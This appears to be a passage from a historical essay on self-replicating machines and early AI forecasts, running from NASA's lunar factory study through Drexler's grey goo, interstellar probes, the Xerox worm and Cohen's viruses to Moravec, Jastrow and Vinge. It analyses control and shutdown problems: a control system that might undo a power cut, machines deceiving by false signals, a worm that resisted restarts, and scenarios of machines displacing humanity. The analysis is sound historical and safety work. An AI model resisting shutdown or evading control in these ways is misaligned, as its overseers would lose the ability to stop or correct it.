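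Sociobiologists explained social behaviour in animals by natural selection. Their critics replied that much behaviour, especially in people, is learned, and challenged them to find the part of the genome that causes selfishness or distrust of strangers. The team pointed out that this objection is much weaker for machines, because a machine's behaviour is in its program, which it can copy to its offspring along with any changes.

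The simplest case is a factory that neglects its other work to reproduce. Suppose ordinary factories spend half their time making products and double in number every two years. One factory in a thousand has a fault that makes it only copy itself, so it and its descendants double in number every year. After 20 years, they make up about half the population, even though no factory wants offspring or dislikes work.

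A preference for kin could spread in the same way. Designers might program machines to repair others of their own kind and dismantle those that were very different, but the team argued that the trait could also appear by chance. A machine that helped its relatives and ignored or disabled others would leave more copies carrying the same program, until after some generations all the machines behaved like this. The team cited the British biologist William Hamilton, who had shown in 1964 that natural selection can favor helping a relative if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, is greater than the loss to the helper. Exact copies meet this condition most easily because they are as closely related as possible.

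The factories would have learned, or been designed, to dismantle foreign machines that disrupt the system. This would cause trouble for the team's own predators, which are machines of that kind. The team did not connect the two ideas.

The NASA team also considered what could follow if machines favoured their kin. If machines attack strangers, letting another machine inspect you closely becomes dangerous, so they may come to recognise relatives by signals instead. An unrelated machine that happens to give the right signal can then obtain repairs, materials and energy, or get close enough to take the other machine apart, without understanding that it is deceiving anyone. This leaves it more resources for copying itself, so the false signal spreads. Machines that happen to detect the deception keep their resources, so the ability to detect it spreads too.

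The team thought cooperation between unrelated machines might evolve too. It relied on the American biologist Robert Trivers, who had argued that animals may help non-relatives if they live a long time, stay in contact and depend on one another. The help should require little of the giver and greatly benefit the receiver, like holding out a branch to a drowning person. Machines would need to remember who had helped them and judge who was likely to return the help, which would give cheats further opportunities. Some biologists believed that pressures like these had driven the growth of the human brain.

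### Could designers stop machines from evolving?

The argument depends on the machines being able to evolve, which requires more than copying. Freitas and Merkle list three requirements that the biologist John Maynard Smith set out: the machines must multiply, offspring must resemble their parents, and the resemblance must be imperfect. Some of the inherited differences must also affect how many copies a machine leaves. If designers can remove the variation, the machines can't evolve by natural selection.

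In 1956, Moore thought that the ability to mutate would be "a doubtful benefit" and that exact copying was safer, at least at first. Ellery and Eiben propose keeping copies exact with the error-correcting codes that spacecraft use, which add extra digits to a message so that the receiver can find and repair mistakes. They consider an error rate of one bit in a billion routine for space systems, and one in 10¹⁵ desirable.

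If the NASA team's lunar factory copied all 272 billion bits of its memory, an error rate of one in a billion would mean about 272 wrong bits in every copy. At one in 10¹⁵, about one copy in 3,700 would contain an error, so a population of a million copies would still include roughly 270 with errors. Most of the errors would probably be harmless or would stop the factory from working, but a single error that helped a factory multiply would be enough for selection to act on. Ellery and Eiben accept that codes for reducing copying errors may slow evolution rather than halt it.

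Detecting errors is easier than correcting them all. Freitas and Merkle suggest a checksum, a number calculated from the instructions. A new machine could not build anything unless its instructions produced the right number. A 64-bit checksum would miss a random change only about once in 18 billion billion times. For practical purposes, this answers the team's argument as it applies to random errors in the program, provided that the checking equipment works. If that equipment broke and later machines inherited the fault, the next error could go undetected, as with the two counters.

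Machines could also pass on traits that are not in their program. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from Chris Phoenix, who studied molecular manufacturing, that a badly made robot arm might tend to build arms with the same defect. The checksum would not reveal the defect, because the instructions would be unchanged. Inspecting the finished parts would help, but only if the inspecting machine had not inherited a fault itself.

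People also disagree about how likely a random change is to produce a working machine. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his proposals for molecular machines, argued that mechanical designs are brittle, meaning that improving one usually takes several coordinated changes at once, while organisms can tolerate gradual modification. Freitas and Merkle report his view that making a replicator that could evolve would be a separate and difficult project. The Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution*, a short comment on this argument, replies that variation takes place in the instructions, so a machine with a brittle body could still evolve if small changes to its instructions often produced working machines. In the case of the factory that neglects its work, changing the share of time it spends on copying might take a change to a single number and no new parts.

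Error checking does little to prevent the deliberate reprogramming that had worried the NASA team when it discussed Asimov's laws. The team noted that an animal's brain cannot rewrite its DNA, but that a factory's intelligence would have access to the instructions it passed on. A factory could therefore pass what it had learned to its copies, and if it could rewrite the program, it could presumably also calculate a new checksum.

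The team saw evolution in machines as a subject for research as well as a danger. *Applications* suggested that biologists might study populations of machines in remote parts of space, because scientists would know the machines' "genetics" exactly but could not easily predict what the population would do. It gave no safety conditions for these experiments.

### Von Tiesenhausen's control system

After the study, von Tiesenhausen (1982), in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, described how people might organise the control of many factories. He drew on discussions with Laing, who had written a note on machine sociobiology during the study in August 1980. Von Tiesenhausen grouped the factories into three levels: a single factory, a field of identical factories, and a group of fields making different things. He then divided the work of control among three systems:

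| Control system | What it does | Where it is found |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Compares the factory's condition with a stored model of how it should be, and corrects any difference | At every level |
| External | Responds to outside events with stored programs, ignoring minor ones, and can learn a little | At every level |
| Intelligent | Learns, reasons and makes decisions in situations that nobody has programmed for | Only at the top, and only if needed |

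Several features would have helped control the population. The intelligent system would have no access to the autonomous one, so it could not interfere with the installation's basic functions. A factory would pass on only subordinate programs and keep its own supervisory program, so most copies would never have the intelligent system. The controller of each field would end growth when the field reached its planned capacity, and would reprogram any factory in which a copying error had occurred. Von Tiesenhausen also suggested that factories could dismantle their reproductive equipment when they had finished with it. This is more reliable than a counter, because a factory with a faulty counter can still reproduce. However, he wanted factories to be able to rebuild the equipment if people needed more growth.

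Von Tiesenhausen was mainly trying to make the factories run reliably, which in places conflicts with being able to stop them. The control system's first task was to keep the factory fully functional, and this would normally override everything else. The system would treat any departure from its stored model as a fault, and it had back-up sources of power. Unless somebody had included a shutdown in the model, it might undo the team's power cut, much as the repair robots in Hogan's novel undid sabotage. Von Tiesenhausen left for further work the question of how far, at what points and in what form people should be able to intervene, so the model did not yet include the people who would be in charge.

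### Rights and displacement

The team's discussion of reciprocal help led it to question whether people should remain in charge of machines. If machines reached that level of social behaviour, it wrote, they might be "so like us that we have no further right to command them", and people should then perhaps "quietly emancipate them".

Elsewhere the team asked whether robots that were intelligent, sensitive and able to reproduce would be legal persons, and therefore slaves if people owned them. It noted that Roman law let parents enslave their children, while modern law does not. It also asked whether machines more intelligent or sensitive than people should have greater rights, and thought that many philosophers who supported animal liberation might say yes.

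The team raised these questions but did not answer them. Social behaviour is weak evidence for rights if it can evolve in machines that feel nothing. Sensitivity, which the team mentioned only in passing, seems more relevant, since a machine that can suffer has interests whether or not it cooperates with others. The team also overlooked what emancipation would mean for its safeguards. A machine with a right to exist could object to predators and power cuts, and perhaps to a limit on its offspring. If people might one day owe machines such rights, they would have to decide on the limits before building a large population.

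Others feared that machines would displace humanity altogether. The team quoted Ralph Burhoe, an American scholar of science and religion, who had asked in 1971 whether people would become the "contented cows" or "household pets" of a new kingdom of life, or whether machines would exterminate them. In 1974 the physicist James Paul Wesley argued that machines would make carbon-based life extinct because they competed with it. He argued that machines were evolving under the same laws as living things, towards greater total mass, faster reproduction, more species and longer lives.

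Wesley's conclusion doesn't follow from competition alone, because competing species can coexist if they rely on different resources. His evidence also came from machines that people built. The team joked that an alien biologist in Los Angeles might take cars for the dominant form of life and people for their detachable brains and reproductive organs. But the number of cars grows only while people choose to make them. A self-replicating factory wouldn't depend on that choice, so Wesley's warning applies much better to the machines NASA was considering than to those he could observe.

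The team called such views unduly pessimistic. It thought people might dominate the machines, the machines might dominate people, the two might live as separate species, or they might form a symbiosis. It found symbiosis the most exciting, because humanity could achieve "immortality" by becoming part of a larger system that spread through space. It gave no reason to think symbiosis more likely than the other three.

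## Molecular machines, space probes and computer viruses, 1980–1986

While NASA's team was designing its lunar factory, other people were thinking about molecular replicators, self-copying interstellar probes and self-copying software. They came to different conclusions about safety. The engineer Eric Drexler expected people to build molecular replicators despite any objections, and wanted defences ready in advance. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman thought a prudent civilisation would not build such probes at all. Programmers had to deal with self-copying software that was already running.

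### Drexler's route to the assembler

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that ordinary machines could build smaller machines, which could build still smaller ones, down to the scale of molecules. Drexler (1981), then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed starting with molecules instead. His paper, *Molecular engineering*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Living cells already contain tiny machines made largely of protein, including motors that turn, fibres that pull, and the ribosome, which follows genetic instructions to build proteins. Drexler argued that if chemists could design new proteins, they could build new machines.

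Designing proteins was difficult because a protein chain works only when it folds into the right shape, and in 1981 nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that engineers didn't need to. Evolution favours proteins that fold reliably, whether or not their folding is easy to predict, but an engineer can choose chains that are predictable. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ would remain. This shows that suitable designs probably exist but not how to find one, for which Drexler relied on known chemical methods of stabilising a fold and on trial and error.

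Protein machines would still need water and moderate temperatures, so Drexler wanted them to build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials. These could work without water and in extreme heat or cold, and could handle more reactive chemicals. He later called such a machine an assembler, and Freitas and Merkle compare it to an industrial robot. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random until some meet in the right position. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule, move it to a chosen spot on the object it was building, and make it bond there. By repeating this, it could build a large object with nearly every atom in its intended place. With the right instructions, materials and energy, it could build another assembler.

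Drexler thought that anyone who denied all this had to claim that protein design would never work, that complex machines could not be made of protein, or that protein machines could not build the second generation. He found each claim hard to defend. But a sceptic could also accept that the route was possible and say it would take a century. In a 1988 note, Drexler pointed to real progress on the first step. Chemists had designed a small protein from scratch that was several times as stable as typical natural proteins of its size, although they still could not predict how natural proteins would fold. Nobody had yet made a protein machine that could build a second-generation machine.

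### When he expected it

In his 1981 paper, Drexler gave no dates and warned twice that it would be foolish to play down the time and effort involved. In the opening chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made him known, he asked how far off molecular robot arms were and answered only that researchers had taken some steps and much work remained. Marvin Minsky, who wrote the foreword, thought it virtually impossible to predict the details of technology more than about fifty years ahead.

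Drexler was more willing to say that assemblers would come than to say when. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, a magazine account of his ideas, sets out his argument that several routes could lead to the assembler, such as protein design and probes that push single atoms around. Each route offered rewards along the way, so people would follow it even if they had no interest in assemblers. Once the assembler was within reach, its benefits would be too great to resist. This is a good argument that research will continue, but it doesn't address how quickly, and it assumes that at least one route leads to a working assembler.

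At a hearing in Washington in June 1992, Senator Al Gore asked Drexler when nanotechnology would arrive. Drexler disliked the question, but people asked it so often that he had an answer ready. He said that 15 years, which meant 2007, "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, described full nanotechnology as still decades away.

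### Did he delay publication?

Drexler had the basic idea as a student in the late 1970s. According to Reason, the physical risks kept him "mum" about it for three or four years. The dates are consistent with this, since the Foresight Institute also traces its discussions of the subject to the late 1970s and his first paper came out in September 1981. This is one journalist's account, but it suggests that fear of misuse affected when he published.

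It may also have affected what he published. The 1981 paper never mentions self-replication directly. The closest it comes is a remark that labour costs could approach zero, even for making "additional production equipment". On safety, it says only that people concerned with humanity's long-range future must consider the "opportunities and dangers" of the technology. By 1985 he was lecturing widely on "replicating assemblers", so any secrecy was short-lived. Unless he used the time to think of safeguards, a few years' silence could probably have achieved little, because the research he relied on was already in the journals.

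### The runaway replicator

*Engines of Creation* explains the danger with some arithmetic. Suppose a replicator contains a billion atoms and can place a million a second. It copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a fast-growing bacterium takes. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, so one replicator becomes

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion.

If the atoms average about the weight of carbon, these machines would together weigh little more than a milligram. Ten hours later they would weigh over 90 tons, and about 38 hours from the start they would outweigh the Earth.

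Drexler pointed out that they would run out of materials long before that. Bacteria can double just as fast, but they have not buried the planet, because they run short of food and other organisms eat them. He worried that designed machines might escape these limits. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he imagined artificial plants that crowd out real ones with "inedible foliage", and tough artificial bacteria that eat almost anything and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem.

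A replicator of this kind would need no intelligence or wish to harm anyone, but it would need full closure in a natural environment, meaning that it could find energy and every necessary material there. Such a machine is much harder to design than one that copies itself in a vat of prepared chemicals, so an accident seems unlikely unless somebody has first deliberately built a replicator that can survive in the wild.

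A population that grew from a milligram in the morning to over 90 tons by the same evening would leave people almost no time to organise a response, so any defence would have to be in place beforehand and work automatically.

### Sealed laboratories and active shields

Drexler thought a ban on assemblers would fail because some country would develop them in secret. He preferred controlling their development, and *Engines of Creation* suggests several ways to do it.

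One was the sealed laboratory, a device about the size of a thumb containing a microscopic workspace with its own assemblers, where people would run experiments from a computer. Only information could leave the device, and any attempt to break in would destroy the contents. Thousands of people could then explore the technology without being able to release anything. But the device would be so intricate that only assemblers could build it, so people would have to develop the first assemblers, which nobody would yet fully understand, without it.

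Drexler also proposed limited assemblers, which could make only certain products or could copy themselves only under conditions that people controlled. These would prevent most accidents, but they would not stop an enemy from building unlimited ones on purpose. To defend against that, he wanted "active shields", machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy germs.

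Active shields resemble the NASA team's predators and, like them, would struggle to keep up with exponential growth unless they could multiply too. They also have to exist before the first dangerous replicator does, so Drexler wanted responsible democracies to develop the assembler first and use it to build the shields. This plan makes safety depend on winning a race, which gives everyone a reason to skip precautions such as the sealed laboratory. A shield that could destroy other people's machines anywhere would also be an effective weapon, and rival countries would recognize this.

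### The Foresight guidelines

Members of the Foresight Institute continued to discuss regulation throughout the 1990s. In 1999 and 2000, after a workshop and several rounds of comments, they turned their ideas into the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, compare them with the rules that biologists adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s.

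The central rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Designers could meet it in several ways:

- The machine could depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- It could depend on a broadcast signal in order to copy itself.
- It could have a termination date in its program.
- It could encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error would turn the whole blueprint into nonsense.

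Encryption deals with evolution, because if one wrong digit scrambles everything, there are no slightly different machines for natural selection to act on.

With a broadcast signal, the machine carries no blueprint. In von Neumann's notation, it would consist of A + B + C, while people kept the tape φ(A + B + C) and transmitted its contents as needed. When the transmission stopped, the machine would have no instructions to follow or pass on. Unlike a generation counter, this arrangement doesn't rely on every copy inheriting a working part, provided that the machines cannot record what they receive.

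Other parts of the guidelines were weaker. One called for replicated information to be error-free, which no copying process can guarantee. The drafters also relied largely on companies to regulate themselves, encouraged by rewards such as cheaper insurance, although they wanted legal penalties for misuse. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both Freitas and Merkle, became the guidelines' first corporate supporter in June 2000. Its president wanted even military funders to insist on them.

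Freeman Dyson thought them perhaps "a bit too cautious", but said people could relax them later, as biologists had done with theirs. He liked the idea of encryption best and wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar against viruses.

The guidelines had a brief effect on American law. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill that required a study of safe nanotechnology, with self-replicating machines and defensive technologies among its subjects. In the final act, the study had to cover only whether it was technically feasible to manufacture things by molecular self-assembly.

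Since nobody had built an assembler, the guidelines had nothing to regulate. The Foresight Institute treated this as an advantage because decades of waiting gave people time to discuss what further rules they needed. This reasoning is closer to Good's in 1970 than to the NASA team's, which relied on the machines being imminent.

### The chemists' objections

In 1981 Drexler noted that thermal vibrations in typical structures are small compared with the distance between atoms. Early critics still said that quantum uncertainty or the constant motion of molecules would make it impossible to position individual atoms, but these objections did not last. In 1989 researchers at IBM dragged 35 xenon atoms across a surface to spell the company's name.

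A better objection came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had helped discover a new form of carbon. Smalley had once admired Drexler. In 1993 he was giving Drexler's books to the university's governors and hoped to make two "nanofingers" that could pick up an atom the way chopsticks pick up food. But in lectures and a September 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that an assembler's fingers would fail for two reasons, which *Drexler Smalley Debate* calls the "fat fingers problem" and the "sticky fingers problem".

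An assembler's fingers are made of atoms, so they can't be much finer than the atoms they handle. The fat fingers problem is that a chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms at once, and there isn't room for all the fingers an assembler would need to control them. The sticky fingers problem is that an atom may bond to a finger and not come off.

Drexler and Smalley debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler said that he had never proposed fingers for each atom. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes control reactions without any, and that they prove molecular machines can build other molecular machines. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler had raised the same limit in 1981, which was why he wanted a second generation of machines.

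Smalley's objection is strongest against a universal assembler that can build almost any stable structure. It is much weaker against a machine that makes a small range of things using tested reactions, since every living cell contains such a machine. This difference matters a good deal for safety because grey goo has to make all its own parts from whatever it finds, so it needs something close to a universal assembler.

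Smalley also believed that talk of danger was threatening public support for nanotechnology, and he had spent a decade campaigning for government research funds. He therefore had a reason to want grey goo to be impossible, but his chemical objections still need to be answered. Other chemists shared his doubts. In *Drexler*, a review of a book about the subject, Atkins complained of "cavalier chemistry" and saw no need yet to worry about assemblers "gone feral".

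The dispute helped to keep Drexler's ideas outside mainstream science. Coefficient Giving's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* suggests that the early advocates annoyed chemists by writing for the public before doing much technical work and by dismissing existing fields. It also says doubts about feasibility may explain the whole outcome, and that explanation seems at least as likely as the first.

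### Drexler drops the replicator

As late as 1999, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle told MIT Technology Review that self-replicating assemblers with robotic arms were the most likely route. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper published in June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), they still considered runaway replicators possible under the laws of physics.

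Drexler now pictured a desktop factory with molecular tools fixed in place. He wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that he should have described it this way sooner, as a bulky machine with "small rubber feet" and no more mobility than a printer. Such a factory could make parts for another factory, so output could still grow exponentially, but nothing inside it could survive or reproduce outside.

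NASA could not have made the same change as easily. Launching supplies was so expensive that a lunar factory had to be largely self-sufficient, whereas a factory on Earth can have its materials delivered.

Drexler's main worry had also changed by 2004, when he wrote that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology amid economic and military competition, rather than an accident. He had discussed deliberate misuse in 1986 too, but readers remembered the gray goo scenario. Most of the Foresight design rules guard against accidents, and a government that wanted a weapon could ignore them.

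### Tipler's missing probes

In 1980 the American physicist Frank Tipler used the idea of self-replicating machines to argue that there are no other intelligent beings in the Galaxy. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the later history of self-reproducing machines, reports that the computer scientist Michael Arbib had already suggested in 1974 using them to send messages between the stars. Each machine would copy itself whenever it had travelled a fixed distance, so that their density would stay constant as they spread outwards.

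Tipler's probes would explore and colonise. Each would reach another solar system, use the materials there to build copies of itself, and send the copies on to further stars. The civilisation would pay for only the first few, and after that it could use the resources of each new system. It could also radio instructions for the latest equipment, so a probe would never become obsolete. Tipler thought that any species interested in interstellar communication would eventually develop such a machine. If one had done so long ago, its probes should be here. Nobody has seen any, so he concluded that no such species exists.

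The argument depends on how long the probes would take. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. If each journey covers 5 light years, crossing it takes 20,000 journeys in a row. Suppose a probe then needs 1,000 years to build its copies, a thousand times longer than NASA allowed for the lunar factory. If a journey takes t years, the whole crossing takes 20,000 × (t + 1,000) years:

| Speed of the probes | Length of each journey | Time to cross the Galaxy |
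|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the speed of light | 50 years | 21 million years |
| One-hundredth | 500 years | 30 million years |
| One-thousandth | 5,000 years | 120 million years |
| 17 kilometres a second, as fast as Voyager 1 | 88,000 years | 1.8 billion years |

The Galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, so even probes as slow as Voyager would have had time to cross it several times. Probes that copied themselves could visit 100 billion stars in that time, but a single probe visiting them one after another, at a tenth of the speed of light, would need about 5 trillion years.

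Tipler's argument holds even if his timescale is off by a large margin, so his other assumptions are easier to challenge. A machine that can rebuild itself from any solar system's rubble may be far harder to make than he supposed. Probes may have come, and nobody has looked carefully enough to find them. Or civilisations may be able to build them and choose not to.

### Sagan and Newman's reply

Sagan and Newman took the last of these positions in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). Sagan had chaired NASA's study group on machine intelligence a few years earlier and was a leading supporter of the search for life elsewhere. He and Newman argued that Tipler had underestimated how much his self-copying probes would multiply. Instead of stopping at a few per star, the probes would keep turning matter into more probes until they threatened everyone, including the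 people who had launched them. A prudent civilisation would therefore never build them, and would try to destroy any it found.

If a 100-ton probe and its copies doubled in number every year, they would use up a mass equal to the asteroid belt in about 54 years. They would not consume the Galaxy at that rate, because they could spread between stars only as fast as they could travel, but they would endanger each solar system within a human lifetime of reaching it.

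Tipler's supporters can answer that a sensible designer would program each probe to make a few copies and stop. But the problem of faulty counters would then recur on a larger scale. If the probes make one copy for each of 100 billion stars, and the limit fails in one copy in a million, about 100,000 probes will multiply unchecked. To keep the expected number of failures below 0.01, the designers would need a failure rate under one in 10 trillion, and they could not recall a faulty probe thousands of light years away.

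So Sagan and Newman had a strong case that building the probes would be reckless. As an explanation of why none are here, their reply is weaker, because every civilisation has to be prudent. Suppose there have been 1,000 civilisations able to build such probes, and each has a 99 per cent chance of refraining. The chance that all of them refrain is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. Their suggestion that prudent civilisations would destroy other people's probes helps, but only if they notice in time. It also brings in something like Drexler's active shields on the scale of the Galaxy, and defenders spread across so many stars might themselves have to be self-replicating.

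Drexler had noted in 1981 that molecular technology bore on whether alien civilisations exist, presumably for similar reasons. None of this helps predict when people might build a replicator. But Sagan and Newman advised against releasing a machine that can copy itself without limit in a place where people cannot stop it. That advice applies even if there are no aliens, and it is stricter than anything the NASA team or Drexler proposed.

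### The Xerox worm

Closure is easy for software replicators because a program needs only memory and a computer to run on in order to copy itself. Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, had about a hundred computers on a network, most of which stood idle at night. John Shoch and Jon Hupp described in *The "Worm" Programs* (1982) how they put the idle machines to work.

A worm was a program made up of segments, each running on a different computer. The segments communicated with each other, and if one stopped responding, the others searched for another idle computer and loaded a new copy onto it. The name came from a "tapeworm" program in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). The worms did modest jobs, such as displaying a message, acting as an alarm clock or testing the network, and the researchers kept them from writing to users' disks.

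One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning dozens of computers had crashed. When somebody restarted one, the worm loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that each new segment failed as soon as it started and the remaining segments kept trying to replace it. They could not tell which computers still held working segments, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

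They had built an emergency stop into the worm. They sent a message over the network telling every segment to shut down, and the worm stopped, leaving about 100 dead machines around the building.

The Xerox worm accident bears on the NASA team's unpluggability problem. The worm could neither form concepts nor write new programs, two of the four abilities on the team's list, yet restarting a computer just gave it another place to run. It kept running without any survival instinct because of a copying error and a maintenance routine that, like the repair robots in Hogan's novel, treated every loss as a fault to repair.

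The emergency stop worked because the error had left intact the part of the program that listened for the stop message. Otherwise, the researchers would have had to find the surviving segments one by one and get into the locked rooms. They could have done this in an office building with a hundred computers, but it would not have been feasible with machines on the Moon.

### Cohen's viruses

The worm was useful software that went wrong, but Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wanted to know what a hostile program could do. In *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984), he defined a virus as a program that can "infect" other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. When somebody runs an infected program, the virus gets that person's permissions and can infect their other programs.

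Cohen had the idea in November 1983 and needed about eight hours to write a virus for a shared university computer. With the administrators' permission, he hid it in a program that other users would want to try. In all five trials, it gained full control of the system in less than an hour, and once in under five minutes. The virus did no damage and left traces so that he could find and remove every copy, and he controlled each infection himself. After seeing the results, the administrators banned further security experiments on their machine. In 1984 he got similar results on a different system with stricter security.

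He also proved that no program can detect every virus without making a mistake. Suppose a detector, D, could correctly report whether any program is a virus. Somebody could then write a program, P, that runs D on P itself. P does nothing if D reports that it is a virus and spreads if D reports that it is harmless, so D is wrong either way.

The proof rules out only a detector that never makes mistakes. A detector can still catch every virus if it also rejects some harmless programs, for example by blocking everything it doesn't recognise. If Drexler's active shields judged unfamiliar machines by reading their instructions, they too would either miss some dangerous machines or destroy some harmless ones.

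Cohen concluded that the only complete protection was to limit sharing, because a virus can spread wherever information can pass from user to user and run as a program. Drexler's sealed laboratory also relied on isolation, but computer users were increasingly connecting their machines because sharing was useful. In November 1988 a self-copying program by Robert Morris, an American graduate student, spread across the internet and caused widespread damage.

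## Forecasts of machines more intelligent than people, 1979–1985

The Xerox worm escaped control even though it had no intelligence. In the same years, several scientists and writers predicted machines more intelligent than people, often within a few decades. Some based their forecasts on measurements of the brain or of computer prices, while others said little more than that such machines would come soon. They also disagreed about whether people should try to stop machines from taking their place.

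### Moravec's comparison with the brain

Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, was trying to make a computer steer a vehicle using pictures from a television camera. His program took several minutes to process each picture, so testing a single change could take hours. He concluded that AI was doing badly at seeing, hearing and common sense mainly because its computers were far too slow. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated in two ways how much more computing power AI needed.

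One estimate used vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends as a picture of a million points. He reckoned that the visual part of the brain was a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells needed for one simple operation on that picture, such as finding edges. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which gives

1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations a second,

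each on a whole picture. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds to do one. Human vision was therefore 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times as fast. Moravec reduced this to about 100,000, because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of the picture.

Moravec's other estimate covered the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion nerve cells, each either firing or not and able to change a thousand times a second. That is 40 trillion bits a second, compared with about 8.5 million for the PDP-10. The ratio is 4.7 million, but Moravec wanted only a rough figure and called it a million.

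A small computer nearly as powerful as the PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. The price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five, as manufacturers put microprocessors into cars and washing machines, and tenfold in the five after that. By about 1988, the computing power of a human brain would cost a million dollars, and 15 years later it would cost as much as a pocket calculator.

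Mistakes about the brain's power change this forecast surprisingly little. If the brain is ten times as powerful as Moravec thought, the date moves by only five years at the usual rate. Without the sudden drop in prices, it moves from 1988 to 1993.

Moravec's argument is weakest in moving from a fast computer to an intelligent one. He supposed that software would keep pace, helped by the faster machines. He pointed out that octopuses and mammals had evolved intelligence separately, so designing it could not be impossibly difficult. But evolution had about a billion years after the first nerve cells, which makes it better evidence that intelligence is possible than that it was ten years away. Moravec also compared AI with early aviation, in which engineers refined their wings after they had engines strong enough to get off the ground. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote. But a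 fast computer does nothing useful without a suitable program, whereas a powerful engine can lift even a bad aeroplane.

The near date did support his practical advice that AI researchers should get much bigger computers and spend less effort on shortcuts for slow ones. He also expected people to be "outclassed" however benevolent the machines were, but that conclusion would hold equally well if the machines arrived in a later century.

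### Evans and Jastrow

The British computer scientist Christopher Evans reached a wide audience with *The Mighty Micro*, a 1979 book and television series. According to *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, Reason's review of the American edition, Evans argued that the cheap microprocessor would multiply brain power as the steam engine had multiplied muscle power, and would change society just as radically.

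Dunham (2023) recalls in the blog post *Google Analytics* that Evans expected cars that could not collide, robotic lawnmowers and a whole library in the space of one book to come soon, and ultra-intelligent machines to come "eventually". Evans's most dramatic prediction was therefore also his vaguest. The analogy could hardly have helped him date it, since steam engines did not design better steam engines. He regarded the coming changes as irreversible and unstoppable. If he was right, people could adapt to them but not choose among them, whereas Good had hoped for safeguards by 1980.

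Robert Jastrow, an astronomer who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, was more definite. In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, a late-1970s essay for Time, he wrote that computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946. He expected computers to become "an emergent form of life" in about 15 years, and silicon to begin to match the human brain in the 1990s.

When people objected that computers have no drives, Jastrow answered that programmers could supply them. His example was Arthur Samuel, who had two computers learn draughts by playing each other. They learned slowly until Samuel made them search further ahead whenever they were losing, which Jastrow called programming in "the will to win". That phrase overstates the change, which was only a longer search. In a 1978 magazine interview, which Afflictor's *I Say That Computers, As We Call Them ...* reproduces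 in part, he also said that silicon life would have no human emotions. Together, the two claims imply a competitor with no sympathy for people, and this did not seem to trouble him.

He expected a period of partnership in which computers would solve humanity's problems and people would supply electricity and spare parts. But he wrote that the partnership "will not last very long" and that humanity's successor would probably be made of silicon. His timing was confused. He used computer trends to predict that computers would match the human brain in the 1990s, but a few paragraphs later he used the history of life to estimate that the new species would take about a million years to evolve.

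Jastrow's *The Enchanted Loom*, first published in 1981, relies more on the history of life. The mammalian brain grew on top of the older reptilian one. Jastrow predicted that a still greater brain would join the human one, producing a form of life as far above people as people are above the early forest mammals.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked this reasoning in The New York Review of Books in April 1982. He wrote that life has no general trend towards intelligence, since most animals are insects and bacteria are thriving. Even if there were such a trend, he argued, it would not apply to machines, because "Computers do not breed". That was true in 1982, but NASA's lunar factory would have reproduced itself. Gould rejected evolution as evidence for the forecast, but he found it conceivable that enough circuits, connected in the right way, could match human thought.

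### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own". He said that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and that the world would pass beyond human understanding.

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes the column, along with Vinge's later account of the term's origin. He first used it on a panel in 1982, when it struck him that once machines equalled people, new ideas would no longer come mainly from people. Von Neumann had spoken of an "essential singularity" decades before, but Vinge thought he had meant technological progress in general. The singularity Vinge had in mind would be caused by the creation of something smarter than a human being. He returned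 to the idea at length in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993).

The column gives no year and no method. The only clue to what "soon" meant is Vinge's remark that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible. This implies that he expected the singularity within about a hundred years.

The claim that people could not understand the world after the singularity does not depend on when it happens, although novelists could write freely about the next two centuries if it were five centuries away. The claim discourages detailed planning for a world run by machines more intelligent than people. But people would still design the first such machine, so they would have to decide what aims to give it.

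### Solomonoff's milestones
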